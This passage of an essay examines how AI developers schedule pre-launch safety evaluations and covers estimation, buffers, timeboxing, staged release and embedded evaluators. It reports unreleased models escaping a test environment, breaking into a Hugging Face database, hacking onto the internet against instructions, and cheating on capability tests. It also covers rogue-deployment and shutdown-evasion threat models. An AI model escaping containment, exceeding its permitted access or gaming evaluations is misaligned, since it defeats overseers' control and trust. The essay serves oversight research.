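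They tried it on nine projects with the same manager, forecasting each one from the records of the other eight. The simulation's dates would have held in eight of the nine projects. PERT's "90%" dates would have held in only one, mostly because the original estimates were too optimistic. The result is impressive, but the sample is small, and the people who ran the comparison had invented the simulation method.

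### What a record of evaluations would need

To use any of these methods well, an evaluation team would have to keep a record of its own work:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Planned days, and when the team made the estimate | An estimate made after the company chose a launch date may be influenced by it |
| Actual days | Together with the planned days, these give the overrun |
| Rounds of fixing and retesting | They show how often a round finds a blocking problem |
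| Tests dropped or left unfinished | An evaluation can finish on time by doing less |
| Why the testing stopped | The team may have met its exit criteria or run out of time |
| How new the model and the tests were | This helps the team choose comparable cases |

A team can easily overlook why past evaluations stopped. If a company has always given its evaluators seven days and they have always stopped on the seventh, a record of the days spent shows only how long the company allowed. Without the reason for stopping, that record could be mistaken for evidence that evaluations take a week and never overrun. Statisticians call such data censored. The team should treat each of these cases as "at least seven days", or it will base its next estimate on old launch dates.

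The team also needs a long enough record of past evaluations. If it has *n* comparable evaluations, the chance that the next one will take longer than any of them is at most 1 in *n* + 1. With nine, the team can therefore reasonably use the longest to set a date it has a 90% chance of meeting. A 95% chance requires 19. Few developers release that many comparable models before their tools and tests change, and Joel on Software advises discarding ratios more than about six months old. Outside evaluators may build a record faster because they test models from several companies. For example, CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations would be enough for a 95% date if half of them were comparable.

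The public dates described earlier are not enough to build a reference class. They show when outside evaluators received a model and sometimes how many days they worked, but not how long the evaluators had expected to need or what they dropped. METR's dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest, since it includes the late notice of a possible bug. If METR and other evaluators published a few such accounts each year with their original estimates, every team could use them, including one with no history of its own.

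### Shared buffers

Even a good estimate will often be wrong, so plans need spare time. People who estimate their own tasks may add a few days to each, but the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued in the 1990s that they then waste those days. His method, critical chain, removes the spare time from each task and puts part of it into a shared buffer at the end of the project.

Sharing one buffer across tasks, instead of giving each its own margin, saves time when the tasks' delays are unrelated. Suppose four tasks, done in order, should take five days each, and each needs a three-day margin for delays. With separate margins, the plan takes 32 days. A shared buffer of about six days gives similar protection, because all four tasks are unlikely to run late, so the plan takes about 26 days. But if one cause, such as a faulty checkpoint, could delay all four, the shared buffer has to be 12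 days and saves no time.

Critical chain assumes that people pad their estimates, but Trietsch and Baker found no tendency to overestimate in any of the project records they examined. If a team's estimates are already too optimistic, cutting them will make its schedule worse.

An evaluation team also has to prevent delays elsewhere from using up its buffer. If a company puts two spare weeks at the end of the plan and training runs two weeks late, the evaluators keep their planned days but have no spare time for a second round of fixes. Separate buffers for late training and rework would be safer, but the rework buffer would have to be large. For the rework loop, a plan based on the average of 15 days needs another 30 to reach 95% confidence, and few companies would leave six weeks empty in case they were needed.

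### Timeboxing

For open-ended work, such as a search for unknown failures, a team can decide how long to search instead of estimating how long the search will take. At the end, it reports what it still doesn't know. This is called timeboxing, and it fixes the finishing date so that only the result is uncertain.

The team can work out beforehand what failure rate a timebox could rule out. Suppose two people each read transcripts for six hours a day over ten days, spending five minutes on each transcript, for a total of 1,440. If they find no failures, the 3/*n* rule lets them say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than about 1 in 480 similar conversations. If the company needs to rule out a rate of 1 in 5,000, it knows in advance that ten days won't be enough, and can add staff, automate some of the reading or allow more time.

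A team can use a timebox honestly if it chooses the length for a reason like this and reports the effort along with the result. For example, the team could report that two people searched for ten days, found the last new kind of failure on day nine, and didn't try fine-tuning. A reader would see that the team was still finding new kinds of failure when it stopped. The team could also summarize the same ten days as "Red teaming found no critical problems," but then readers wouldn't know how little it had established.

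A timebox also hides a gap if the company sets its length by counting back from the launch and then treats the end of the period as a pass. Timeboxes are unsuitable for fixing and retesting. A search can stop at any point and still produce a usable result, but a team that stops between a fix and its retest has a known problem and no evidence that the fix worked. The plan therefore needs a rule, written before the search starts, for what happens if someone finds a serious problem on the last afternoon.

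### Who is allowed to change the estimate?

A manager who hears that an evaluation will take between 5 and 45 days can point out that 5 is possible and schedule 5. The estimate was accurate, but the schedule leaves no time for a fix in the half of cases that need one.

Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate misstatement, in which planners give figures that will get their project approved. Past data can correct honest optimism but do little about deliberate misstatement, because the planners don't want an accurate forecast. He thinks misstatement is more common where competition is strong, as when cities compete for national transport funds. Laboratories racing to release a model are under similar pressure. Flyvbjerg's remedies are independent reviewers who make their own reference class forecast, rewards for accurate forecasts, and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead.

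In a laboratory, this could mean that evaluators write down their estimate before anyone proposes a launch date, and that someone with no stake in the launch checks it against how long past evaluations took. This reviewer should be able to raise or lower the estimate, because evaluators who expect managers to cut their figures have a reason to inflate them.

Managers would still have to decide what to do when a date is not feasible. The Navy's report says they must then change the resources, the performance they require, or the schedule. The head of a laboratory could likewise hire more testers, drop a test and take responsibility for dropping it, accept a lower chance of finishing on time, or postpone the launch. But nobody should be able to argue an estimate down from 45 days to 20 without changing the work or the staff. An estimate protects evaluation only if the people who set the date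 can't negotiate a shorter one like this. GPT-4o's testers had told OpenAI's leaders that time would be short, but they still got only a week.

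## Can evaluation be separated from the launch date?

Even with a good estimate, evaluators have to bargain with managers over the last few weeks before a launch. A developer can rely less on those weeks by doing more of the evaluation at other times. It can test at set intervals during training, judge in advance what the next few models could do, release a model to a few users first, or give outside evaluators year-round access. AI companies have tried versions of all four.

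### Testing at set intervals

A developer can schedule tests by time, by the computing power used in training, or by events such as the end of a training stage. METR's December 2025 comparison of safety policies quotes several such rules:

| Policy | When the developer tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 version) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of other improvements |
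| Naver, a South Korean internet company | Every three months as a goal, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | Before the first external release of a new model, and again if a later version is materially better |
| OpenAI | Before releasing a frontier model, and for big advances in agents, even those used only by staff |
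| European Code | Light tests at points the developer chooses, and a new report on its most capable models at least every six months |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to measure improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI rules apply when there is a new model or a significant change, so they set no fixed interval.

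Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and said it had used the extra time to improve the tests. Testing at fixed intervals also sets deadlines, but missing one by three days doesn't break a promise to customers. Anthropic replaced the policy again in February 2026, with one built around published risk reports.

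Testing at intervals requires a safety margin, because models keep improving until the next test. Suppose that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous and that time horizons double every four months. Over six months they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so a company that tested every six months would have to act once a model's time horizon reached about 14 hours. If it tested every three months, it could wait until about 24 hours.

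When tests are scheduled by computing power, the intervals between them get longer as training goes on. If a training run will use 16 times the compute of the last fully assessed model, a rule that requires a test at each fourfold increase leads to one test at four times that model's compute and another at 16 times. If the computers work at a constant rate for 16 weeks, the first test comes in week 4 and the second at the end, just before the launch. A company that wants a test in between has to add one based on time.

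### Danger before the launch

In January 2025, METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued that testing a model just before its release comes too late for some of the worst risks. Crash tests work for cars because a car mainly endangers people after someone has bought it. METR described three ways in which an AI model could do harm while it is still inside the company:

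- Someone could steal the weights. Taking a model off the market stops customers from misusing it, but stopping a training run doesn't prevent the theft of what the company has already trained.
- Employees could misuse the model, and a test that comes after they have started using it can't prevent this.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

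METR wanted developers to forecast what their models would be able to do, and to test for dangerous abilities before staff used a model widely. It also wanted better security and more openness about unreleased models. It still wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which it called probably necessary but not sufficient.

Events in July 2026 supported the argument. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. Apollo Research's *Embedded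 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

But the attack happened during a test of the models' cyber abilities. Running such tests earlier would only have created the same danger sooner, unless OpenAI had also contained and monitored the models properly.

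Testing before internal use doesn't remove commercial pressure either. OpenAI withdrew the model that had published its results, improved the safeguards and then restored staff access. An OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that the withdrawal came "at expense to internal acceleration". As companies rely more on their own models to write code, delaying internal use will slow their work more, and managers will have a stronger reason to hurry the evaluators.

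California law requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Transformer reports that companies file these assessments privately and that the law sets no minimum standard for them, so outsiders can't tell how much testing they're based on.

METR has tried to fill part of this gap by assessing whole companies, a plan it set out in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR designed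 the exercise to be repeated periodically, whatever the companies were releasing, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one for August to October 2026.

No launch depended on the report, so METR didn't have to finish it before a release date. The companies still had a lot of control. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

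### Judging the next six months in advance

An evaluator can also do part of the next evaluation before the next model exists. METR did this in November 2025, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire the resources it needs to run independently and evade attempts to shut it down. METR then asked whether OpenAI's models could create either danger within about six months, and answered in three steps:

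1. It checked that the model fitted the trend. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This fell between the predictions of two trends that METR had published earlier, in which time horizons doubled every seven months or every four.
2. It projected an upper bound. By resampling its data many times, METR got a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It began each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already had a similar model for two months. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile, a value that only one projection in 40 exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes.
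3. It compared the bound with the level it thought dangerous. METR believed that most other ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for either danger.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Doubling 2 hours 42 minutes every four months for seven months (five until April, plus the 60 days) gives only about nine hours. METR's figure is higher because it allows for faster growth and for the model being better than it appeared.

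METR had two main reasons for thinking that a 20-hour time horizon was not dangerous. First, to make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to do almost all the engineering with very little supervision, since checking and correcting its code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail half of 20-hour tasks and more than a fifth of five-hour tasks. Second, AI agents had done worse in real life than in tests. Some could finish hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

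This kind of projection can save a lot of work on small updates. If OpenAI had released a slightly better model in January 2026, METR would have had to repeat the first step, but it could have reused most of the other two. It would have needed the new model for less time, and a fixed launch date would have put less of the work at risk. But the saving applies only to the two dangers METR considered. It didn't assess whether Codex-Max could help with biological weapons or whether it behaved as OpenAI intended, so those tests would have taken as long as before.

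The method would fail if the trend broke. If time horizons had started to double every two months, they would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 30 hours over the same seven months, well above METR's limit of 20 hours. METR warned that a breakthrough in training methods or an unusually large increase in computing power could cause such a break, and that it had been making these projections for only about eight months.

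Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, points out that the faster progress METR found at Anthropic a year later is visible only if unreleased models are included. An evaluator who tests only released models could therefore keep relying on a trend that no longer holds.

The first step can also fail. METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating, so it relied on the long-term trend and OpenAI's own test scores. The trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it, so most of the evidence on that question came from OpenAI.

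### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can divide the launch into stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which its own staff first used under restrictions. In its launch announcement of 3 September 2026, OpenAI said the model would go first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

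Each stage can provide evidence for the next. Real users outnumber testers and ask for things that no tester thought of. If the first group sends 30,000 requests and a certain failure never appears, then by the 3/*n* rule it probably happens in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 requests of that kind. But organisations chosen by OpenAI are unlikely to try to build a weapon, so their requests show very little about how well the safeguards will work against people who do.

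A staged release gives evaluators more time only if the developer is prepared to stop between stages. A few days between stages is hardly enough to notice a problem, and fixing and retesting a model takes ten working days in the earlier rework example. If the developer announces every stage's date in advance, evaluation is still tied to launch dates. The developer could instead open the next stage after, say, two weeks without a serious incident, once evaluators have read every transcript that the monitoring software flagged.

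Staged release doesn't work for downloadable weights, because the company can't take them back. It also doesn't address METR's argument about internal use, because staff are the first users and their stage needs its own tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff.

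Embedding outside evaluators at the developer could save much of the time they now spend waiting. METR waited five days for OpenAI to answer its most important questions about Codex-Max. An embedded team could have asked them months earlier. It could also have developed tests on earlier models, and this might have helped Apollo when it found that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected it was in a test.

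By December 2026 the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited access, and needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, red teaming and safeguards | Early stage |
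| OpenAI | Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

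METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October. The six evaluators have company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's development came from a months-long investigation with deep access, but redactions hide some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

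OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Zvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed assessment covers less. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI defends the arrangements by saying that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work.

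In September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders proposed standards in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who control what they write, receive no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture may find the last condition hard to meet, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

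Evaluators who work to their own timetable could also lose influence over the launch, because a report published in March can't stop a company from releasing a model in January. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. Standing access would protect evaluation only if the company also had a rule against launching without an up-to-date assessment.

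### Safety cases during training

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply this kind of rule to training by requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Missing evidence would pause the run and delay the launch, so evaluators would no longer have to make up for delays in training.

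Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. In the terms that Zvi quotes, it will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not get them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Their written reasoning would reveal it if they did.

An evaluator could disprove any of these claims, which makes them more useful than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". But they are still too vague to be exit criteria. Before testing begins, somebody has to decide how strong a test must be and how many clean results are enough.

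Pausing training is also expensive, since thousands of chips may stand idle. Managers could press evaluators to approve the next stage of a run, just as they now press them to approve a launch. But an internal training date is easier to move than a launch date the company has announced to customers.

OpenAI has started to write safety cases and is giving Transluce some of the documents. It announced its embedded assessments only in mid-November, so Transluce's six-week assessment and Apollo's four-month assessment could not have ended by early December. The proposal would affect other developers only if they adopted it or a law required it.

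### What has to wait for the final model?

None of these methods lets evaluators test the final model before it exists. They can only reduce the amount of work that has to wait for it:

| Can happen earlier | Has to wait |
|---|---|
| Designing and debugging tests, and finding the best prompts and tools | Running the main tests on the final checkpoint and comparing the results with earlier ones |
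| Long searches for unknown failures in late checkpoints | A shorter search, aimed at whatever has changed |
| Trials with people, using a similar model | Deciding whether their results still apply |
| Building classifiers and trying to get past them | Attacking the exact combination of model and safeguards that customers will use |
| Agreeing on exit criteria and drafting the report | Retesting late fixes, finishing the report and making the decision |

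Safeguards probably need the most attention just before launch. A classifier that works well with one model can miss harmful requests that the next model doesn't refuse. Any change to what a model refuses, such as the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2, therefore requires retesting the safeguards. Outside testers also need time with the final combination of model and safeguards. AISI couldn't verify that combination for GPT-5.5.

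Early testing could make a short final window realistic by finding most of the serious problems sooner. In the earlier rework loop, where half the rounds find a problem that blocks the release, the company needs 45 working days to be 95% sure of finishing. If early testing cut the chance of a blocking problem to 10% per round, the company would have a 90% chance of finishing in five days and a 99% chance of finishing in 15. At 5%, it would have a 95% chance of finishing in five days. These rates of blocking problems are invented, and a developer would have to find the real ones in its own records.

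A window this short works only if the final model closely resembles the checkpoint that evaluators have already studied. The developer would have to stop changing the model and its safeguards when the window opens. It would also need a written rule stating how large a difference in the results would require a full evaluation. Without one, a manager could describe any difference as minor in the week before the launch.

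Some problems will still turn up late, like the possible bug in the last checkpoint of Codex-Max. A company should therefore be able to delay the launch by at least ten working days, which is enough for one fix and one retest. The simplest way to keep that option is to announce the date only after the final model has passed its first round of tests.
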